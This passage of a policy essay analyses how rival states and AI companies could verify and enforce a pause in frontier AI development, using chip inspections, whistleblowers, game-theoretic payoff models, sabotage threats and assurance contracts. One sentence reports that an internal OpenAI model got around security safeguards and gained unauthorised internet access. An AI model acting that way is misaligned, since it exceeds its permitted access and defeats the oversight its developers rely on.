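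Parshall is more optimistic about searching within a country that cooperates. Even 16 H100s use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, around the clock, so they would stand out unless they were on the premises of a much larger customer. Utilities have found similar loads before. BC Hydro in Canada compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

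Parshall proposes random inspections to find chips behind a larger customer's meter. A company that wanted to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years, using groups of 16 chips, would need about 130 sites. Such a group might go unnoticed in about 235,000 places in the United States, but inspectors would have to find only one of the 130. About 2,600 random visits a year would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding one within two years. For 10²⁷ FLOP, the company would need about 1,300 sites, and inspectors would need to make fewer than 300 visits a year. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the 30,000 or so that American workplace safety inspectors make.

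These figures assume that every visit to a site with hidden chips uncovers them. Two years is also far too long if the response window is short. At 2,600 visits a year, the chance of finding one of the 130 sites within three months is only about 31 per cent, slightly less than the one-third minimum in the earlier enforcement example. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 21,000 visits a year.

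Parshall's method also depends on honest electricity data and free access to buildings. It suits a government that is willing to keep an agreement but fears that a domestic company will not. It would be of little use to A if B's government controlled the electricity company and was doing the training itself.

Whistleblowers can help in either case. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million. A government could stop its employees from contacting foreign inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. Governments could set up a whistleblower programme now, since it needs laws and money but no new technology. It works best against large projects. Parshall's 130 sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians and building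 staff might notice the equipment too, whereas a single container would involve far fewer people.

### When a violation needs less computation

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. At the current rate given in Parshall's paper, efficiency triples each year, so the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP because models trained with that much could be dangerous. The parties would have to lower the cap to 10²⁶ after two years and 10²⁵ after four to keep out equally capable models. Over those four years, the smallest site inspectors had to find would shrink from 100,000 chips to 1,000. If limits on research slowed the gains to 50 per cent a year, each tenfold fall would take between five and six years.

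Better chips add to the problem because the same computation needs fewer of them. Parshall's two-year search also assumes an agreement that slows progress. At current rates, a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would overtake it. Someone trying to cheat today would therefore use more chips for less time, which would make the site easier to find but shorten the time available for the search.

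Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. The computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so the EU's fixed threshold covers more models each year. Some researchers recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would suit a law meant to single out the largest models, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would have to keep lowering its threshold. Each reduction would bring more companies and buildings under inspection, and the parties might have to negotiate it just when one of them was close to a breakthrough and tempted to break the treaty.

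A cap on training also misses other ways to improve a model. Ansari lists training an existing model further, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, and using more computation when the model runs. The MIRI draft treaty partly addresses this with a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP. A limit on a country's stock of chips covers all of these methods because it applies whatever the chips are doing, but it also restricts hospitals and businesses that only want to run existing models.

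### Should chips report violations or prevent them?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a more ambitious tool, an extra processor that supervises each AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant case. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the technology as needing research and cited its designers' view that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

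Rivals would also have to trust the factory. The paper suggests taking apart and testing one device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these tests would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10 per cent.

These processors could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the processors would report what the chips had done, and each government could still use its chips however it liked. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would not run forbidden work, and nobody could change the rules without electronic signatures from all or most members.

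The paper argues that the ruleset, though it looks safer, could give a successful cheat a bigger advantage than a verification-based agreement would. A government that detects a violation of a verification-based agreement can resume its own development at once. Under the ruleset, its chips are still locked when a rival finds a way around the restrictions, and the rival could refuse to sign an update that fixed the weakness.

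In the paper's earlier model of a broken agreement, if winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement pays only if the first side to break it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If quick reports keep that chance down to 60 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, compared with 1 for keeping it, so neither side is tempted. If locked chips delay the rival and raise the chance to 90 per cent, breaking it is worth about 1.22, and the agreement has an enforcement problem.

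If a verification-based agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race. The ruleset would also be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive lead, because even an immediate report would come too late. The paper did not consider that plausible in 2025.

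## What would a pause between rival states require?

A pause would stop the advance of AI capabilities for a time. Because developers can still build better models within a compute cap, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. They would also have to agree on how to respond to violations and when to resume development. The detailed proposals for a pause are based on quite different views of what the American and Chinese governments want.

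### Three designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the strictest design, MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. The treaty would limit training runs and unmonitored chips, and ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The halt could last for decades. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project by other means.

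Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want such a halt once they accept that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Leaders who believed this would mostly face an assurance problem. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips, so the draft treaty lets each run its own checks. Its provisions for sanctions and disruption matter most against countries that stay outside it and governments that secretly back a project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

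*AI 2040 Plan A* assumes that the two countries would be more tempted to cheat. The plan, which is a recommendation, not a prediction, comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapsed.

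The aim is a "trustless" deal, in which neither side can defect even if it wants to, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* replies that no such system is trustless, because each government must still trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. That is true, though a government could reasonably prefer trusting a few devices and procedures to trusting its rival. The critique's stronger point is that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change.

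In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He does favour agreements with China and, according to ABC News, ranks them by feasibility. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself.

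The payoffs support his ranking. A government gives up little by forgoing AI-designed germs, which could also harm its own people, so T is unlikely to be far above C. Self-improving AI, however, could be worth a great deal to the only government that had it. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent. The comparison is weak in one respect. A few hidden missiles changed little when each side had thousands, but a country that secretly exceeded the speed limit could use each improved system to build the next, and its lead would grow.

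| Design | What it restricts | What it presumes about the two governments | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Both fear superintelligence but distrust each other | Small research projects and hidden chips |
| Plan A | Frontier development, for five years | Either might cheat if it could | Undeclared data centres |
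| Amodei: ban on narrow uses | Biological weapons and similar uses | Neither gains much by breaking it | Secret weapons work |
| Amodei: tests before release | Release of untested models | Both will show the models they release | Models used only in secret |
| Amodei: speed limit | Rapid self-improvement | Both value safety more than a somewhat faster pace | How much an AI system contributed to its successor |

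### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan's model examines whether two tempted governments could sustain a pause. The leader and a follower six months behind have both stopped improving their AI, though their safety research continues. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control. If one advances alone, it gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are therefore

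C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

T is above C, so this is an enforcement problem. By the earlier formula for deterrence, (T − C) / (T − R), the chance of a timely finding must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. At that level a breakout would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time, but the country would be deterred because it would lose 1.5 if it failed, more than twice the 0.7 it would gain if it succeeded.

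Monitoring also places a burden on both countries. Gan measures its intensity by the average number of findings a month it would produce during a breakout, and sets the burden on each country at 27 times that number. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the follower. Gan gives the follower the same 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. Deterrence then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, which puts the burden on each country at 0.86.

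Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5. That is enough for at most 0.056 findings a month. Even if the two governments spent the whole gain on monitoring, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance would have to spend about 5.2 and would do better to race. The Cold War question of how much verification is adequate therefore also involves an upper limit here, because demanding high confidence could itself rule out the agreement.

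### Why time runs out

The response window shrinks even if both countries comply perfectly. The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from what the leader has already discovered). Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes and there is less left to learn, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped.

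Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years of pause, a secret programme could do its own research four times as fast as at the start. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 5.74, rather than to 3, because diffusion wouldn't speed up.

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, and these cost more.

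| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average time to a finding that still deters | Cost of monitoring to each side | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0. Deterring a breakout leaves the countries better off than racing until month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. By month 24 they could still deter a breakout, but doing so would leave them worse off than racing. If monitoring costs half as much, they can tolerate a catch-up time as short as 3.45 months, and cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause are then left, about as long as the follower would need to catch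 up, so from that point the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't begin.

If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, so no pause could start at the original cost, though halving that cost would make one possible.

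These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the values of survival and control, the risks in each case and the costs, and says that no evidence guides the first two. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from an AI Futures Project scenario, and the 81 per cent share for diffusion comes from fitting the model to them. Other assumptions are the growth of computing power, the returns to research and the follower's fixed 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit can come as early as month 12.4.

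The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats falls behind for a time, but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout would be worth 3.2 only if it could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's weapons. If a temporary lead is worth much less than 3.2, the follower is less tempted to cheat and the pause can last longer.

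The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as a secret programme can draw on a growing stock of chips, a longer pause leaves less time to respond to it. Freezing the stock would remove this cause, but Plan A lets the stock grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that growth in computing power is good while the two sides cooperate, provided they have prepared to limit it if the deal breaks down. On Gan's numbers, a five-year pause with growing computing power would need much cheaper monitoring or a larger gain from cooperation.

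One way to increase the gain is to require both countries to do as much safety research as the leader does. In Gan's example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the limit to month 25.5. By improving the agreement, the requirement makes it worth more monitoring and less tempting to break.

### The same pause as an assurance problem

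Changing one of Gan's inputs turns the pause into an assurance problem. Suppose both governments think that a country advancing alone runs the same 40 per cent risk of catastrophe as two countries racing. C and R stay at 2.5 and 1.0, but T falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.2, and S falls to 0.4. Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, and the confidence threshold is

(1.0 − 0.4) / ((2.5 − 2.2) + (1.0 − 0.4)) = 2/3.

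A government that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will comply would now comply too, without any monitoring or penalty. The 32 per cent minimum no longer applies, because a violation would bring no gain. Inspection should also be cheaper, since a willing government would cooperate with it.

The countries would still want a monitor, since without one each has to trust the other to hold back. With the monitor that barely deterred a tempted government at the start of the pause, each willing government needs to be only 37.5 per cent sure of the other's restraint, because it would have some chance of learning about a breakout in time. If they keep the same monitor, that chance falls to 17 per cent by month 24, and the confidence each government needs rises to about 50 per cent. The margin of safety still shrinks over time, but it does so gradually, and two governments that trust each other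 enough can continue the pause past month 18.9.

Whether two governments face an assurance problem or an enforcement problem, each must be able to resume development, because a government that could never restart would have to be far surer of its rival before pausing. Each must also control its own companies and deal with countries outside the agreement. Both sides racing remains a stable outcome, so a serious false alarm could end a pause that both wanted. A new leader who thinks a lone programme could be made safe would also turn an assurance problem back into an enforcement problem. Even two willing governments therefore have some reason, while they still agree, to build the stronger monitoring that an enforcement problem requires.

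### Checking limits on research

A pause that restricts only chips will weaken as algorithms improve. Steady improvement gives some warning, but a single idea can bring a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Their draft treaty therefore restricts research too, so governments would have to verify limits on work that may leave no physical trace.

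*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how rival states might verify limits on such research. The main difficulty is that some research needs very little computing power. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

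Two facts make secret projects easier to detect. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips, and larger numbers of chips are harder to hide. Second, few people have the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors can interview them, intelligence agencies can watch for unexplained hiring, and governments can offer rewards and asylum to those who report a secret project.

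Scher lists 28 possible measures. The most promising measures for known companies use AI to screen code and records, and alert a human only when something looks like forbidden research. This would expose fewer trade secrets. Governments could also station auditors inside companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

Inspectors could also use the large monitored clusters to detect secret research done elsewhere. Suppose a hidden team discovers a better training method with eight chips. To get the full benefit, it needs thousands of chips, which are easiest to find in a data centre under inspection. If operators must submit the code for every large training run, inspectors can look for methods that nobody had published before the pause, so a team that used its discovery there would reveal it. This check fails only if the team also has a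 large secret data centre, which makes the search for hidden chips more important.

AI could undermine these measures. As long as research needs scarce experts, a secret project has to recruit people who might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, a government needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and thinks AI may do much or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the main cause of faster progress since the summer of 2026. Waiting for perfect verification tools could therefore mean starting a pause after human witnesses, one of the best sources of evidence, have become less useful.

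AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies and could read their messages, work logs and code. Two willing governments could begin this quickly. But an inspector who can read a company's code can also learn how to copy its models, so the proposal faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspections would also cover only the companies that inspectors know about.

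Criminal penalties would help with companies and academics. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure the paper calls speculative. But no criminal law would stop a government from running its own secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for dealing with such projects. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the other cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power. That may reflect good compliance, but it may also mean that governments hesitate to make a formal accusation, which would be a serious weakness in an agreement that leaves only months to respond.

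### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Once a monitor has found a breakout, the simplest response is to resume development. In Gan's example this is credible because the expected gain of 1.2 exceeds the expected loss of 0.8. By restarting, the country recovers half of the control, which is worth 4 in full, and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy it. The loss consists of 0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 from an extra 20 per cent risk of not surviving, since survival is worth 1.

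The result changes if a race is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project's scenario suggests. In Gan's simulation of that scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed this would not restart the race, so detection would not deter the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, when monitoring again becomes too expensive. Governments could maintain the pause through the opening months only if they already trusted each other or had another penalty available.

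Sanctions are one such penalty. If detection brought sanctions worth 1 on top of the restart, the minimum chance of detection would fall from 32 to 22 per cent. But sanctions work slowly, and a breakout might succeed within months. Sanctions also can't take back chips a country already has. China and the United States each trade so heavily with the rest of the world that other governments would hesitate to punish them for long. The threat is more convincing against a smaller country that must import its chips.

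Sabotage could work faster. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that would give one of them dominance. Plan A's compute destruction relies on a similar threat, which has an advantage over threatening to restart the race, because a government that finds a race too dangerous might still be willing to destroy the chips that make one possible.

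Suppose a strike would leave both countries without advanced chips, an outcome worth 0.8 to each. The injured side would prefer that to waiting, which is worth 0.6, so the threat looks credible. Now suppose a strike might also start a war worth −10 to each. Striking is then better than waiting only if the chance of war is below about 2 per cent. If the injured side expects to fall behind by waiting and values that at −4 instead of 0.6, it would accept a chance of war of up to about 44 per cent. Between nuclear powers, the threat is therefore believable mainly from a government that sees losing the race as a disaster, which is also the kind of government most likely to strike over a false alarm.

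This is the strongest reason to worry that enforcing a pause could cause the war it is meant to prevent. According to the Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have raised related concerns about sabotage, including the risk of escalation, unclear limits and the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing. Proponents reply that the threat of sabotage already exists and could support a more cooperative arrangement. This reply has some force because, if states might attack each other's projects during an unrestrained race, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, the danger of enforcing a pause should be compared with that risk rather than with peace. Inspectors could lower the risk by giving each side better evidence and a chance to explain itself before anyone acts. But a treaty that obliged its members to strike would prevent them from treating an ambiguous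 finding cautiously.

Resuming development is thus the safest response to a violation between the United States and China, though it is a weak one when a race looks suicidal. The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and sanctions and leaves stronger measures open. That order allows time to correct an error, but it also uses up some of the time available to respond. As a practical compromise, the accusing side could restart at once, in public and under inspection, while the two governments argue about the evidence, and stop again if the accusation proved false.

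### Countries outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China fully complied with a pause, others could continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries alone perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. A 36-month pause would therefore need others to join before it ended.

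Even if a pause is an assurance problem for Washington and Beijing, it could be an enforcement problem for an ambitious third country. That country could catch up while the two leaders stand still, and it may care little about the balance between them. The MIRI draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join, and restricts exports of chips and chip-making equipment to those that don't. These terms resemble the payments and trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

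Some other countries would also have leverage over the terms. A coalition could not control new chips without help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could ask for a lot in return. The United States and China would also have to hold their own allies to the pause. If the United States overlooked a secret project in an allied country, China would have little reason to treat it differently from an American violation.

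### How long, and on what terms to restart?

The length of the pause depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, which experts dispute. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

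In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. That falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for a year, and to 27 per cent if both sides do. A treaty's benefit comes from making a longer pause possible, since a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent if it lasts two years and to 2.3 per cent if it lasts three. A government might therefore get most of the safety it needs from its own lead if Amodei is right about the time required, but it would need its rival to pause too if Lifland is right.

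The parties also have to decide what ends the pause. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including a several-year record of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions, and wide agreement that the methods work. Such conditions avoid restarting before it is safe, but governments could disagree about whether they had been met. A fixed date could arrive too early, but it is easy to check and protects the final months, because a breakout that needs five months can't succeed if everyone restarts in four. A critique titled *AI 2040* argues that Plan A is only half of a deal because it describes in great detail how to make computing power visible but has no real procedures for making decisions.

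Whether a pause continues or lapses by default matters most if the two governments disagree. If it continues until both vote to end it, a government that wants to leave has to cheat or withdraw. If it lapses unless both renew it, either can end it openly, and the other at least knows when the race begins. Regular renewal would therefore suit rivals who have little trust in each other, though each review would also let them bargain for better terms by threatening not to renew.

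A pause that collapses could leave the world in more danger than before. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares unused computing power to dry tinder, which could feed a much faster race once the deal broke down. At the growth rate in Gan's model, countries would have 16 times as much computing power after two years and do research about four times as fast. After five years, they would have about 1,000 times as much and do research about 32 times as fast. Gan's model also assumes that two years of safety research removes about seven-eighths of the danger at any given level of capability. If that research went badly, the countries would resume development at a faster pace without being much safer.

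The low figures for a joint pause also assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other, perhaps by stopping its programme. If the second country continues its own development and its weaker safety research, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. An agreement that expires on the day of the restart would therefore lose much of the pause's benefit. The agreement would also have to cover how carefully both countries develop AI afterwards, and inspectors would have to stay on to check.

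## Can competing AI companies slow down together?

Unlike rival governments, which have no authority above them, American AI companies have to obey American law. A law could therefore impose the kind of penalty that turned an enforcement problem into an assurance problem in the earlier example. No such law existed in early December 2026. The companies had made statements, taken some steps of their own and signed a White House accord that has no legal force.

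### What employees and company leaders said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

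The signatories asked for the option of slowing down but did not promise to use it. The pressure they described exists in both assurance and enforcement problems, since slowing down alone is worse than racing in either table. The statement was more useful for making their views public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A company willing to slow down may race only because it doesn't know that its rivals are willing too, and a public list of signatories makes that mistake less likely. But most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies move.

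Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September. Within nine hours the CEOs of three competitors, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He argued that American companies should slow by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

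These endorsements involved little commitment, because nobody specified a pace. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the calls for a slowdown were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had a related worry, which was that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front, so it has a selfish reason to favour joint restraint. That doesn't make its promise less reliable, because a company that profits from an agreement has less reason to break it.

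### Which steps cost something?

Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Even a company that cared only about winning might well have stopped to fix that security problem.

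Anthropic's steps are more informative because no incident forced them. On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

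As a third step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the wait.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model gives a much lower figure for the time Anthropic gave up, because its other research continues during the pause.

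| Measure | Estimated median delay, from the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks that the first figure is slightly too low and that all the estimates are very uncertain. Even so, they suggest that the pretraining delay was a weak signal of whether Anthropic would give up its lead, which is what rivals want to know. A late product may lose Anthropic sales, but a few days is a small part of a lead. In the earlier two-stage example, a first step distinguished willing companies from tempted ones only if it covered at least half of what was at stake. This delay covered much less,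 so a tempted company could have made it too.

The staff transfer is probably the strongest of the three signals, since it takes people at Anthropic away from work that would help it win the AI race. But Anthropic could move them back, and better alignment also improves its product.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. That is plausible, but the embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if Anthropic let them report on its training schedule.

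The 14-day wait is even harder to check. A verifier would have to know when training ended, which models count as advancing the frontier, and what staff used them for during the two weeks. Anthropic itself decides the first two. A law would face the same difficulty. In its estimate for the longer wait, the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could advance in small steps and never have to wait.

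### Should one company stop alone?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Suppose it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where nobody can stop the AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The promise then delays that point by 6 × 14, or 84 days. His main objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

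The best answer starts from how close the companies are. If Anthropic stopped completely, the frontier would advance again once the next company caught up, which Amodei says would rarely take more than a few months. Stopping alone might therefore directly delay progress by little more than the 84 days that Häggström finds so contemptible. Any larger effect would have to come from persuading others. Häggström's camp accepts this and calls its policy "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

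Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, puts numbers on the case against. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it moves fast, and only 60 per cent if it leaves the field to a less careful rival. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. To include the hope of persuading others, add a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome if everyone slows down, and let f be the probability that the others follow. Stopping first is the better choice when

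0.95f + 0.60(1 − f) ≥ 0.80,

that is, when f is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If Anthropic thought its own fast development had only a 70 per cent chance of going well, f would need to be just 29 per cent. If it thought itself no safer than its rivals, any chance of persuading them would be enough.

The argument for carrying on therefore depends heavily on a company's opinion of itself. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, none of them stops. I don't expect outsiders to settle that disagreement from the companies' own accounts.

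### Promises that depend on the others

A company can promise to pause if the others do, instead of stopping first. Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract, and it binds nobody until enough people have made it. Crowdfunding works this way when a site charges backers only if a project reaches its target. Treaties with minimum-participation clauses work similarly. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

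Suppose three companies, X, Y and Z, are considering a pause. The table gives X's payoffs, and the other two have the same ones.

| What Y and Z do | X pauses | X races, assurance problem | X races, enforcement problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| At least one races | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the assurance problem, X should pause without a contract only if it is at least two-thirds sure that both Y and Z will pause too. If Y and Z decide independently, X has to be about 82 per cent sure of each. X needs no particular level of confidence to sign a promise to pause that takes effect only once all three have signed, because signing can't leave it pausing alone. If Y or Z refuses, X is free to race and gets 2, just as if it had never signed. If both sign and everyone pauses, X gets 4. Once the pause begins, any company that broke it would lose 1.

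In the enforcement problem, X has the same reason to sign, since 4 is better than 2. But once all three have signed, X can get 5 by racing in secret while Y and Z pause. Y and Z can do the same, and if all three race, each gets 2 and the contract achieves nothing. The condition in the promise covers only who signs, so it doesn't remove the temptation to race afterwards.

This also limits how much the contract helps willing companies. X may know that its own payoffs fit the assurance problem but not whether Z's do. Z would sign either way, so X can't tell from the signature which payoffs Z has. X no longer has to fear that Z will stay out, but Z might still cheat.

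The minimum number of signatures also affects the incentive to sign. Suppose a pause by only two of the companies would still be worth 3 to each of them. If two signatures are enough, a tempted Z can openly stay out and get 5 while X and Y pause. If the contract needs all three, Z's refusal means that everyone races, and Z gets only 2. Requiring unanimity removes the reward for staying out, but it also lets any company block the pause, including one in deadlock. And Z may not believe that X and Y would race if it refused, because they would still rather pause as a pair.

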